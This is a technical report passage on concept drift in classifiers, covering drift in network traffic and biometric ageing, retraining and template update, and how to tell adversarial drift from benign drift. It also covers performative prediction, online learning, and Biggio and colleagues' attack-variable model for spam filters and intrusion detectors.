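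Benign drift is harder to isolate for detectors of malicious traffic. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, studied traffic from July and August 2016 that contains port scans, denial-of-service attacks and a botnet. Because attacks make up less than 2% of the data, they measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. In cross-validation within each period, a detector using six basic flow features averaged 0.934. When the same kind of detector was trained on only the first two days, its coefficient fell as low as 0.027 within about a month. Both the normal traffic and the mix of attacks changed in that time, so the drop can't be attributed to benign drift alone.

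### How retraining works, and what it restores

The usual remedy is to train the classifier again on newer data. Soukup and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Train a classifier on a reference set, such as the first week of traffic, and record how much it relies on each feature.
2. For each new day, measure how far the distribution of each feature has moved from the reference set.
3. Average these distances, giving more weight to the features on which the classifier relies most.
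4. If the average exceeds a threshold, replace the oldest examples in the reference set with labelled examples from the new day, and train again.

With 33 retrainings in the year, the mean F1 rose from 0.546 to 0.857. Weighting the features made almost no difference, since a version without weights reached 0.856 with 28 retrainings. When the 28 services that had drifted most often were excluded, retraining held the mean F1 for the others at 0.91, though this took 53 retrainings.

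The alarm in this procedure uses no labels, so it can miss real drift that hardly affects p(X). This may have happened in the TLS archive, where F1 sometimes declined for weeks between retrainings while the measured drift barely rose. The alarm could also be raised needlessly. Traffic differs at weekends, and the distance then came close to the threshold although the classifier performed about as well as on other days. Soukup and colleagues advise against retraining on a fixed schedule, because many retrainings would be unnecessary and a model refitted too often may come to depend on unstable features.

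Labelling is the most demanding part of retraining. In the device laboratory, labelling every flow and retraining each week removed almost all of the decline, but required about 33,000 labels a week. Azizi and colleagues therefore compared ways of retraining with fewer labels. Every method kept the old examples and added the new ones.

| Flows that receive a label | Share labelled | Mean macro-F1 |
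|---|---|---|
| Those that a drift detector flags | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| A random sample, as many as the detector flags each week | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| A random sample | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Those about which the classifier is least confident | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| A random sample, larger in weeks with more drift | 0.083% | 0.893 |

Labeling a random sample of flows worked better than labeling the flows that looked most unusual. The comparison in the first two rows is not entirely fair, since the random version used nearly four times as many labels. It used more because the detector that learned only from its own selection flagged fewer and fewer flows over time. The results for one smart speaker suggest why random sampling did better. The speaker's F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in a single week of summer 2022 and was 0.389 a week later, even after retraining on flagged flows. The detector had picked flows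 from only some of the speaker's new patterns, so the classifier never learned the rest. A random sample covers new patterns in proportion to how often they occur. In the two rows with 0.1%, where both methods used the same number of labels, random sampling also beat selection by low confidence, but only by about one point.

A labelling budget of 0.1% comes to roughly 33 flows a week for 21 types of device. At that rate, drift is a thousand times faster per labelled example than per flow. The per-example rate matters for the window trade-off, which depends on the number of labelled examples. On a busy network with few labels, drift may therefore be slow relative to the traffic but too fast for the people labelling it to keep up.

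Retraining also fails when the data change sharply from one period to the next. Michel and colleagues trained a detector on each half-week of traffic and tested it on the next. Its coefficient still dropped to 0.046 in the second half of the third week, because the traffic had changed since the half-week used for training.

### A model of ageing

As a person ages, their new biometric samples resemble their enrolled template less, so their similarity scores fall. Impostors' scores should not fall in the same way, because their samples never matched the template. Ageing therefore shifts the distribution of genuine scores, p_t(X|L), and raises the false rejection rate, but leaves the false acceptance rate roughly unchanged.

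To estimate the speed, researchers fit a mixed-effects model. For person i on attempt j, made t_ij years after enrolment, a simple version is

s_ij = (β0 + b0_i) + (β1 + b1_i) × t_ij + ε_ij.

Here β0 is the average score at enrolment and β1 is the average change per year. Both are called fixed effects because they are the same for everyone. The random effects b0_i and b1_i give each person their own starting level and slope. The last term, ε_ij, stands for everything that differs from one attempt to the next, such as lighting and pose.

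Fitting a single line to everyone's scores could give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of ageing. Suppose one person scores 0.90 after one year and 0.89 after two, and another scores 0.75 after six years and 0.74 after seven. Each loses 0.01 a year, but the line that best fits all four points falls by 0.03 a year because it also includes the difference between the two people. The mixed-effects model avoids this error by estimating the change within each person, which requires several samples from the same person over a long time.

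In an invented example, the average score at enrolment is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.70. If the average falls by 0.01 a year, it reaches the threshold after 10 years, and if it falls by 0.02 a year, after 5. At that point the system rejects half of all genuine attempts, so its useful life ends before then. The next table assumes that an average person's scores vary between attempts according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04.

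| Years since enrolment | False rejections at a loss of 0.01 a year | False rejections at a loss of 0.02 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% |

If the operator tolerates one rejection in ten, the template lasts a little under 5 years at the slower rate and about 2.4 years at the faster one. Some people reach the limit much sooner. If someone starts at a mean score of 0.77 and loses 0.015 a year, their mean score falls to the threshold after 4 years and 8 months.

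Scores need not drift across the population even if every individual ages. Suppose that everyone must enrol again after ten years, as with some passports, and that new people join at a steady rate. In the first decade after the system starts, the templates grow older on average and the genuine scores drift downwards. After that, the mix of new and old templates stays the same, and so does p_t(X|L). At the slower rate, the system would then have a poor but stationary error rate, rejecting about 16% of genuine attempts by average users each year.

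### Faces, fingerprints and irises

For adult faces, the standard reference is the work of Best-Rowden and Jain, who applied mixed-effects models to police photographs. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) reports that part of this work used two commercial systems to study the effect of elapsed time. In *Longitudinal Study of Automatic Face Recognition* (2018), Best-Rowden and Jain found that genuine scores, which measure the similarity between photographs of the same person, declined over time. The systems could still recognize 99% of people after about six years, at a threshold that accepts one impostor in 10,000. The 2019 paper criticizes earlier research for looking mainly at genuine scores. The same decline in these scores can be harmless or serious, depending on how close the impostors' scores are.

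Fingerprints and irises change less. Yoon and Jain, in *Longitudinal Study of Fingerprint Recognition* (2015), analysed police records of 15,597 people, each with at least five sets of prints taken over at least five years. Similarity scores between prints of the same finger fell significantly as the interval between them grew, yet accuracy remained stable for up to 12 years, the longest interval in the data. Accuracy was much less certain when one of the two prints was poor quality. For irises, NIST's report *IREX VI* (2013) found no widespread ageing effect in adults over periods of up to nine years, although scores declined for a small percentage of people.

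Faces change faster in children because children are still growing. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) fitted a mixed-effects model to 2,763 genuine scores and set its thresholds with 3.38 million impostor scores. The average genuine score fell by 0.22 standard deviations a year for each of two face-recognition systems and by 0.24 for the two combined, which is nearly one standard deviation over four years. *Face Recognition In Children* (2022) used a richer model with age at enrolment, elapsed time and gender as explanatory variables, and let the effect of elapsed time vary from person to person.

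Later systems are more accurate but still have trouble with children. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) tested MagFace, a neural network for face recognition, on images taken up to eight years apart. With a threshold that accepts one impostor in 10,000, MagFace matched 82.25% of the pairs that showed the same child. This figure pools short and long intervals, so some of the missed matches have nothing to do with ageing.

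*Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) compared each participant's later images with the first one, using commercial and open-source algorithms. Scores declined gradually with every algorithm but varied more within a day than between days. For a current system, a bad angle may lower the score more than months of ageing do. In the model, ε_ij is therefore large compared with the yearly slope. With the invented figures above, the noise in one attempt equals four years of ageing. Detecting one year's loss in one person, at twice its standard error, would take about 128 attempts at the beginning of the year and another 128 at the end. Pooling many people over several years makes the slope measurable.

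### Template update

Since the loss depends on the age of the template, a newer template restores the score. The operator can ask people to enrol again, which is reliable but inconvenient. Many systems can instead update the template automatically:

1. Compare the new sample with the template and accept the claim if the score exceeds the usual threshold, here 0.70.
2. Compare the score with a second, stricter threshold, for example 0.80, to reduce the risk of storing an impostor's sample.
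3. If the score exceeds that as well, replace the template with the new sample, or store the new sample beside the old one.
4. Use the updated set of templates for the next attempt.

In the worked example, replacing the template every two years would keep the average person's mean score at 0.78 or above and false rejections at or below about 2%. Without updates, false rejections would reach 11% after five years and 50% after ten. This assumes that each new template is as good as the first. A blurred image accepted as the new template would lower every score until the next update.

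Automatic update works best for frequent users, who need it least. Someone who uses the system every day initially has about an even chance of scoring above 0.80 on each attempt, and so gets a fresh template within days. Someone who returns after five years has a mean score of 0.75 and only about a one in ten chance of exceeding 0.80. After ten years, the chance is below one in a hundred. The stricter threshold therefore excludes the samples that are most informative about ageing, much as the drift detector in the device laboratory left out part of the smart speaker's new behaviour. Lowering the threshold would admit more of these samples but also more impostors, and an attacker could target a template that is updated with any sample that passes.

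## What makes a change adversarial

One test for adversarial drift is whether the data would have changed in the same way if a different classifier had been in use. A face ages at the same rate whichever system checks it, while a spammer who misspells "free" usually does so because a filter looks for the word. The test separates most benign drift from most attacks, but it also catches people who respond to a classifier without wanting it to err. A definition of adversarial drift must therefore also require that the change was meant to make the classifier err.

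### Replacing the classifier

Let p_t^f(X,Y) be the distribution of the samples that would arrive at time t if f had been the deployed classifier until then, with the rest of the world unchanged. A drift is independent of the classifier if

p_t^f(x,y) = p_t^g(x,y) for all classifiers f and g and all pairs (x,y),

and it depends on the classifier if the equation fails for some f and g. Biggio, in *Wild Patterns*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts ordinary and adversarial tasks in these terms. In the classical statistical model, the source of the data does not depend on the classifier, and the noise is random. Under attack, the source does depend on the classifier, and someone crafts the noise to cause errors.

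One example in the slides is a filter that adds up a weight for each word and blocks a message if the total exceeds 5. "Buy" has a weight of 1 and "viagra" a weight of 5, so the filter blocks the message "Buy Viagra!", which scores 6. "Conference" has a weight of −2 and "meeting" a weight of −3, so a spammer who adds both words lowers the score to 1, and the message passes. If the operator had instead deployed a filter that gave "conference" and "meeting" no weight, the padded message would still score 6, and the spammer would have to try something else, such as writing "vi@gra". The drift therefore depends on which filter the operator deploys, even if the spammer and the product stay the same.

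The comparison concerns the mail that arrives, before any sorting, because a new filter always changes what reaches the inbox. It must also give senders time to react, since a filter influences spammers only through what they observe or guess about it. If the operator swapped filters at midnight and nobody noticed, the next morning's spam would be the same as before. The alternatives must include having no filter at all, because a spammer who copies a trick from an old forum post might write the same message under every filter on the market, and only the absence of a filter would reveal his response. For a poisoning attack, the comparison should replace the training procedure instead of the filter, because the attacker is responding to how a classifier will learn.

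A single drift can have both benign and adversarial causes. Suppose 40% of spam contains "free" in January, when the filter does not check for the word. The operator then deploys a filter that does, and by July the share has fallen to 25%. If it would have fallen to 35% under the old filter because fewer spammers were offering giveaways, then 5 of the 15 percentage points have an outside cause and the other 10 are a response to the new filter.

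### Signs that often accompany an attack

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three signs of adversarial drift. It results only from changes to malicious samples, it depends on the deployed classifier, and it always targets that classifier's performance. Another familiar sign is that the data change again after each repair. Dependence on the classifier is the test given above, but each of the other signs can be missing from an attack or present without one.

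An attacker who wants a message to pass must get it across the classifier's boundary, so adversarial drift tends to head in that direction. But ageing also moves genuine scores towards the threshold, and some attacks miss. If a spammer misspells the wrong word, p_t(X|M) changes but the message still goes to the spam folder. Sethi and Kantardzic consider a drift relevant only if it lowers the classifier's performance, which would exclude this failed attempt even though it had the same purpose as a successful one. Some attacks are not aimed at the current boundary. Baqazi's *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a summary of work by Kantchelian and others, includes changes designed to make future evasion easier.

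Attackers can usually change only the samples they control. A spammer can rewrite his own messages but not those of the office he writes to, so p_t(X|M) changes while p_t(X|L) does not. The same pattern appears when spammers switch to selling different products without trying to evade the filter. A poisoning attack on an intrusion detector, however, can change data the operator has labelled L.

Renewed change after a repair is the most suggestive of these signs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how spammers began putting their text into images to get past filters that read only text. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both measures, and researchers turned to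 visual features that separate spam images from photographs and plots. Such a sequence is hard to explain unless someone was watching the filter. But operators tend to retrain after a drift, so new changes will follow repairs in any stream that keeps drifting. Servers in the TLS archive, for example, kept changing their certificates whether or not anyone had retrained a classifier. And an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt may have no reason to change again.

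### Matched pairs

Benign and adversarial changes can look alike in the features. For each of the three applications, the following pairs compare a benign change with an adversarial one.

| Change | Effect on the data | With a different classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New topic in the mail | Unfamiliar words appear | The topic would still have arrived |
| "free" spelled "fr.ee" | An unfamiliar word replaces a familiar one | No reason to misspell if the filter ignores "free" |
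| Aged face | Genuine scores fall | The face would have aged anyway |
| Photograph held up to the camera | Impostor scores rise | No use for a photograph if the system checks fingerprints |
| New application on the network | Normal traffic moves away from the model of normal traffic | People would still have used the application |
| Intrusion shaped to resemble normal traffic | Malicious traffic moves towards the model of normal traffic | A detector with other features would call for other shaping |

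In the biometric pair, the comparison has to be about what the person presents to the camera, because a different matching program would give different similarity scores even for an unchanged face. The two changes also cause opposite errors, with ageing leading to false rejections and the photograph to false acceptances.

In network intrusion detection, benign and adversarial changes can cause opposite errors. Biggio and colleagues point out that anomaly detection treats all unusual traffic as intrusive, so a harmless new application sets off false alarms, while an intrusion made to look normal causes no alarm. In spam filtering, the type of error doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change, because a new spam topic and a disguised spam word can both let more spam through.

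Attackers work under constraints that can leave traces. Biggio notes that people must still be able to read a spam message, an intrusion must still run on the target computer, and a fake biometric trait is not a perfect replica of the live one. In the extreme case, which Sethi and Kantardzic describe, the features show no trace because attacks imitate benign samples so closely that the two classes overlap. Retraining on the same features then fails, and the designer has to find new ones.

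### Response and intent

In harder cases, it helps to ask whether the change is a response to the classifier and whether its author makes it to cause an error.

| Case | Response to the classifier? | Change made to cause an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers start selling a new product | No | No |
| An honest sender rewords a newsletter to pass a filter | Yes | No |
| A spammer uses a language model to correct his English for readers | No | No |
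| A spammer uses a language model to find wordings that pass filters | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker waits until natural drift has weakened the filter | Yes, in its timing | Yes |

Spammers always want their mail to get through, but they usually change products for commercial reasons. The resulting change in wording is benign by this standard, even if it lets more spam through. The same change is adversarial if a spammer picks the product because filters do not yet detect its vocabulary.

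The newsletter sender responds to the filter as directly as a spammer does. He replaces "free" with "complimentary", perhaps after testing both versions, only because of the filter. But his message is legitimate, and he wants it labeled correctly. Sender and recipient may disagree about the correct label, as when a company that bought a list of addresses sincerely believes its newsletter is welcome, though it is spam by Fawcett's definition. The rewording then causes an error that the sender does not recognize as one. It is not adversarial in purpose, but it gives an operator who wants to keep the message out the same problem as deliberate evasion.

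An attacker can keep a message template until ordinary changes in the mail have made the filter unreliable, and then send it. The drift is benign, but the sudden arrival of his messages is adversarial because he timed it to exploit the filter's errors. He would have chosen a different moment if the filter had different weaknesses. A record of which samples someone had manipulated would miss this attack, since he never altered the messages.

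A change intended to make a classifier err is always a response to the classifier in the broad sense, since people disguise words to fool filters only where filters exist. But a response can lack that intent, as the newsletter example shows. Adversarial drift is therefore the part of classifier-dependent drift caused by people who want the classifier to err. The rest is benign in purpose, even though it would have been different under another classifier.

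### Spam written with language models

Language models have changed the wording of spam on a large scale, for reasons that are not obvious from the wording. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured this change in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, a collaboration between Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the data were unsolicited and malicious e-mails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers assumed that people had written all the messages sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they could estimate a detector's false positive rate from the share of those messages it classified as machine-written.

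By April 2025, language models had generated 51% of the spam and 14% of the messages in business email compromise, a fraud that typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer. The machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but did not differ significantly in urgency, a standard way of pressing the reader to act. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Hao's conclusion that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their e-mails "rather than altering attack strategies".

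Better English makes a message more convincing to its reader, which would be useful even without a filter, and Barracuda thinks it probably also helps the message get past detection systems. The study also found reworded variants of the same message, which Barracuda takes as a sign that attackers test which wordings get past defences and which attract more clicks. Testing against defences is a response to the classifier meant to cause an error, whereas testing for clicks is ordinary marketing. The researchers inferred these motives from the text of the messages, which does not show which test a variant was for. The 51% therefore measures how spammers write and cannot be used to work out what share of the resulting drift is adversarial.

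### Response without hostility

Data can change in response to a classifier even when no one is attacking it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. If a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because it expects a default, the higher rate makes a default more likely. The customer is not trying to prove the bank's model wrong, and in this case the higher rate makes the prediction more accurate.

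Let θ be the parameters of the deployed model and D(θ) the distribution of features and outcomes that follows from deploying it. D(θ) is p_t^f without the time index. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times gives the same distribution. This assumption rules out drift with outside causes and attackers who get better with practice.

A designer who retrains repeatedly chooses as the next model θ_{t+1} the one with the lowest expected loss on D(θ_t). A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that it induces returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on how strongly the data respond. The distribution map D is ε-sensitive if

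W1(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ ε‖θ − θ'‖ for all θ and θ',

where W1 is the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, with work measured as the probability moved times the distance it travels. Unlike total variation, it takes into account how far the samples move.

The convergence theorem also requires that the gradient of the loss change by at most β per unit of change in the model or the data, and that the loss curve upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere. One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a unique stable model. With a factor of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

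Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the theory with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model forecasts that the outcome will be 1 with probability ½ + θX. Suppose, with figures chosen here for illustration, that the true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.1θX, so the forecast slightly shifts the outcome in its own direction. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches a stable value of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.2222. The model with the lowest expected squared error on the data it induces has θ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, because a forecast further from ½ makes the outcomes more predictable. Its error is only slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2000 against 0.2006), but the example shows that a stable model need not be the best one.

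The theorem gives no guarantee if the response is too strong. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and always 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A spammer evading a filter can respond similarly. Suppose the filter gives "free" and "winner" almost equal weights, and he disguises whichever word has the greater weight. A tiny change in the weights can make him switch words, so the distribution of his messages jumps and no finite ε describes his response. The combined mail of thousands of spammers with different habits may change more smoothly.

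Strategic classification is a special case in which people adjust their own features before a classifier judges them. A person with features x picks the x' that maximizes

u(x',θ) − c(x',x),

the benefit of being judged on x' minus the cost of getting there from x. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues take the benefit to be −θ·x', so that applicants want a low predicted risk of default, and the cost to be ‖x' − x‖²/(2ε). Setting the derivative to zero gives x' = x − εθ for the features that applicants can change. If ε is 0.1 and the number of open credit lines has a weight of 2, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.2 on the scale of the data. Whether they will repay stays the same.

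Applicants who will repay and applicants who will default make the same adjustment. The favourable decision they seek is correct for those who will repay, as it is for the sender of a welcome newsletter, but wrong for those who will default. The formula includes the applicant's benefit but not whether the decision is correct, so it cannot distinguish the two groups. The framework describes how data respond to a model regardless of motive, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly notes that adversarial attacks can also count as performative prediction.

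### Adversaries in online learning

In online learning, where a learner makes predictions one at a time and sees the result after each, "adversarial" instead describes a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of data, including the worst. The adversary need not be a real person. The weather is adversarial in this sense if the forecaster makes no assumptions about it.

The usual measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule on the same sequence. Suppose a learner has to label 100 messages L or M, and an opponent who can calculate each answer beforehand makes the opposite label correct. The learner is wrong all 100 times. The better of the two rules "always L" and "always M" is wrong at most 50 times, so the regret is at least 50. If the learner chooses partly at random, the opponent can no longer calculate each answer beforehand. Against N fixed rules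 over T rounds, a standard method keeps the expected regret to at most √(T ln N / 2), which is about 6 for two rules and 100 messages.

An oblivious adversary chooses the whole sequence of examples before the first round. It may know the learner's method but not its random choices. An adaptive adversary picks each new example after seeing what the learner did in earlier rounds. The difference matters only for learners that use randomness, since anyone who knows a deterministic method can work out its answers in advance. A spammer who writes a month's messages in advance, guessing how the filter works, is close to an oblivious adversary. A spammer who rewrites his messages each time the filter blocks them is an adaptive one. The drift theorems that limit the rate of change to Δ cover the first spammer but not the second.

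Regret also means something different in the two cases. Against an oblivious adversary, the best fixed rule would have faced the same data as the learner did. An adaptive adversary would have sent different data if the learner had used that rule, so the rule might have done better in practice even if the learner's regret is low. Similarly, a stable model in the coin example is the best one for the data it induces, but another model could do better on the data that it would induce.

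Recent work connects the two fields. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to performative stability, whatever the distribution map. In the example where retraining alternates between 1 and 0, no single model is stable, so the result can only apply to a mixture of models. If the designer switches at random between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.49, zeros and ones come up equally often, and no fixed forecast would have done much better on those outcomes. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithm for convex losses that allows the distribution to jump, as the evading spammer's does. But stability achieves little against such an opponent, since in the example the outcomes remain as hard to predict as a coin toss.

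### What a single history can show

Under the counterfactual definition, whether a change was adversarial cannot be determined from the recorded data alone. Suppose an operator deployed the classifiers f_1, f_2, …, f_T in turn and knows exactly which distributions p_1, p_2, …, p_T arrived. One account is that the same data would have arrived under any classifiers. Another is that each p_t was a response to the classifiers in use up to then, and that other classifiers would have led to different data. Both accounts give the recorded data the same probability, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the data does not change the odds between them.

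In the example of the word "free", the operator sees the word's share of spam fall from 40% to 25%. To separate the outside cause from the spammers' response, the operator would also need to know that the share would have been 35% under a filter that was not in use in July. Collecting more messages would give a more precise estimate of the 25% but would not reveal the 35%. Observing repeated filter changes does not solve the problem either, because if the mail tends to change when the filter does, spammers may be reacting to the filter, or the operator may be retraining it because the mail has begun to change.

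Image spam is an example of this ambiguity. Its volume declined after 2007, and Biggio and colleagues call the cause debatable. The new filters may have driven spammers away from images, or spammers may have given them up because images took more time to produce and more bandwidth to send. If time and bandwidth fully explain the decline, it would have happened without the filters.

Background knowledge can still make one explanation far more plausible than the other. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for thousands of senders to start writing "che4p", so evasion is the more likely explanation even before anyone looks at the dates. Assumptions can also help. If the same filter always induces the same distribution, as Perdomo and colleagues assume, then something other than the filter must have caused any change in the mail while the filter stayed constant. But an attacker who slowly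 discovers the filter's weaknesses violates that assumption, and also changes the mail while the filter stays constant.

Standard drift detectors cannot establish whether a change is adversarial. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future (2024)* distinguishes performative drift, which a model's predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, and notes that these detectors cannot tell the two apart. Evidence about a second classifier under the same conditions would separate them, for instance from running two filters side by side on comparable mail. Even that evidence would show only that senders responded to the filter. It would not reveal their motives, since newsletter senders and spammers would both react.

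### An attacker in a causal taxonomy

The joint distribution does not record causes, so *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) models them directly, using structural causal models. In such a model, a rule produces each variable from its direct causes plus random noise, and a graph shows which variables cause which. Drift is then a change in some part of the model, and the paper distinguishes five types.

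| Type of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The distribution of an outside influence | Weather patterns shift and alter the demand for energy |
| Endogenous | The rule that produces a variable from its causes | Office staff write "call" instead of "meeting" when they arrange appointments |
| Target | The rule that produces the label | Patients become resistant to a drug |
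| Confounder | The distribution of a common cause of a feature and the label | Patients arrive with more severe disease, which affects both treatment and recovery |
| Structural | Which variables are causes of which | A new tax begins to influence demand |

The office example is this report's own and uses the three-word filter. The other examples come from the paper, whose table pairs exogenous drift with virtual drift. That pairing does not hold for every graph. In mail, where the label comes before the words, a change in the share of spam is exogenous but is still real drift, as the earlier table with two days of mail shows.

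Barboza and colleagues do not include an attacker or a deployed classifier among the causes, but their framework can accommodate both. A spammer who starts to disguise words changes the rule that turns the label M into a set of features, which is endogenous drift. If the graph also includes the deployed classifier as a variable, the spammer adds an arrow from the classifier to the features by starting to respond to it, just as the new tax adds an arrow to demand. This is structural drift. The arrow need not create a cycle, since today's classifier depends on yesterday's mail and influences tomorrow's.

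The arrow from the classifier to the features may be hard to identify from data. In simulated streams of 20,000 samples, Barboza and colleagues changed part of the model every 2,000 samples and tracked the features, the relation between features and label, and a classifier's accuracy. The types of drift mostly left different patterns, but confounder drift resembled exogenous drift in the observed features. They accept that distinct patterns do not guarantee that the changed mechanism can be identified from observations alone, and they suggest using interventional data. Even if the arrow were correctly identified, it would be the same for the reworded newsletter and the disguised spam. To tell them apart, the model would need another variable for whether someone altered the sample to mislead the classifier.

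## Adding an attack variable to the joint distribution

Biggio and colleagues added an attack variable, A, to the joint distribution in their 2014 framework for testing classifiers under simulated attack. A is 1 if someone manipulated the sample to mislead the classifier and 0 if not. It describes how a sample came about, so two messages with the same words and label can have different values of A.

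### From two factors to three

The model starts from p_D(X,Y) = p_D(Y) p_D(X|Y), the distribution behind the designer's data D. This decomposition suits the purpose because an attacker can do two things in its terms: change how many malicious samples arrive, or change their features. Adding A by the chain rule of probability gives

p(X,Y,A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y,A).

The equation holds for every joint distribution of three variables, so it assumes nothing yet. Its new parts are p(A=1|Y), the share of attack samples within a class, and p(X|Y,A=1), the attack distribution. A classifier does not see A, so what it faces is the sum over both values:

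p(X|Y) = p(A=1|Y) p(X|Y,A=1) + p(A=0|Y) p(X|Y,A=0).

The substantive assumption comes next. Biggio and colleagues keep stationarity for unmanipulated samples only:

p(X|Y,A=0) = p_D(X|Y).

Any other part of the distribution that the attack leaves alone, such as the class prior, also keeps its value from D. The model therefore excludes benign drift unless the unmanipulated part is also allowed to depend on time.

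Training data and test data each get their own version of the model, p_tr and p_ts. To model an evasion attack, the designer sets p_tr equal to p_D and puts attack samples only into p_ts. To model a poisoning attack, the designer puts them into p_tr. Each version needs a class prior, an attack share for each class and an attack distribution for each class that has attack samples. In spam filtering, p(A=1|L) is usually 0 because a spammer can't rewrite other people's legitimate mail.

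One sentence in the 2014 paper describes p(A=1|Y=y) both as "the probability that an attack sample belongs to class y" and as the percentage of class y that the adversary controls. These are different quantities, and only the second fits the mixture equation. If spammers manipulate 40% of spam and no legitimate mail, an attack sample is certain to be spam, but only 40% of spam consists of attack samples.

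Suppose a filter detects 95% of unmanipulated spam and 30% of the attack samples.

| Per 1,000 spam messages | Number | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanipulated | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Attack samples | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 310 |

The filter detects 69% of spam overall. Attack samples make up about 90% of the spam it misses but only 17% of the spam it detects, so an operator who looked for manipulation only in the spam folder would badly underestimate it.

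### What the data reveal about A

Nobody records A in operation, and the numbers an operator can observe fit many values of the attack share. If detection falls from 95% to 69%, attackers may have manipulated 40% of spam and got 70% of the manipulated messages through. They may also have manipulated 27% of spam and got all of those messages through, or manipulated all spam and got 31% through.

The features narrow this range somewhat. Let a be the attack share within spam. Unmanipulated spam can't contribute more of a word pattern than the stream now contains, so

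(1 − a) p_D(x|M) ≤ p_ts(x|M) for every pattern x.

If the share of spam with "free" falls from 40% to 25%, then a is at least 1 − 0.25/0.40, or 37.5%. This bound relies on the stationarity assumption. If the share would have fallen to 35% anyway, as in the earlier example, the bound drops to about 29%.

The assumption can also fail without any benign drift. A spammer has no reason to disguise "free" in a message that doesn't contain it. If spammers disguise only messages with the word, they need to alter just 15% of all spam to bring its share from 40% to 25%. The unmanipulated remainder is then 85% of spam, and 29% of that remainder contains "free", not the original 40%. Let s(x) be the probability that an attacker manipulates a sample with features x. The unmanipulated samples then follow

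p(x|M,A=0) = p_D(x|M) (1 − s(x)) / (1 − a),

which equals p_D(x|M) only if s(x) is the same for every x that occurs. The 2014 model therefore describes attackers who choose their samples without regard to content. Its authors avoid the difficulty in their three experiments, where the adversary manipulates either all the malicious samples in a dataset or none. For a partial attack, a designer could let A=1 mark every message from a spammer who disguises words when it pays, including those he leaves alone, but A would then describe the sender and no longer the sample.

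### Drawing samples from the model

The factorization also gives a recipe for building a training or test set of any size n:

1. Draw a label y from p(Y).
2. Draw a value a from p(A|Y=y).
3. Draw a feature vector x from p(X|Y=y,A=a). If no formula for this distribution is available, pick x at random, with replacement, from a stored set of samples with that label and that value of A.
4. Add the pair (x,y) to the set, and repeat until it holds n pairs.

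If 60% of messages are spam and 40% of the spam consists of attack samples, a test set of 1,000 messages contains on average 400 legitimate messages, 360 unmanipulated spam messages and 240 attack samples. The stored sets for A=0 come straight from D, and those for A=1 come from the designer's attack simulation. The designer repeats the procedure for each pair of training and test parts in a cross-validation and averages the results. The designer leaves the values of a out of the finished set, so the classifier gets only what it would get in operation, but can store them separately to draw up the table above.

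Step 3 can make a test look more informative than it is. If the attack is a fixed rule φ that turns each original into one altered version, 50 malicious originals yield at most 50 different attack samples. A test set with 240 attack samples would then contain each one about five times, and the repeats add no evidence about the attacks that are missing.

The recipe draws every sample independently, which does not suit some poisoning attacks. An attacker may design each poisoned message for a training set that already contains the previous ones. Biggio and colleagues therefore draw all the pairs of y and a first, then the features of the unmanipulated samples, and finally the attack samples one at a time. A single attack distribution no longer fully describes the attack, because the tenth poisoned message depends on the nine before it. Each simulation produces only one possible history of the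 attack, so the designer has to simulate the whole sequence several times to learn how much the damage varies.

### Several attack variables

An impostor can attack a system with two sensors by faking a fingerprint, a face or both. The model then uses one variable for each kind of manipulation, A = (A_1, …, A_m), and the factorization keeps its form. With two variables, the impostor class becomes a mixture of four groups, and p(A|Y) must include the probability of each combination.

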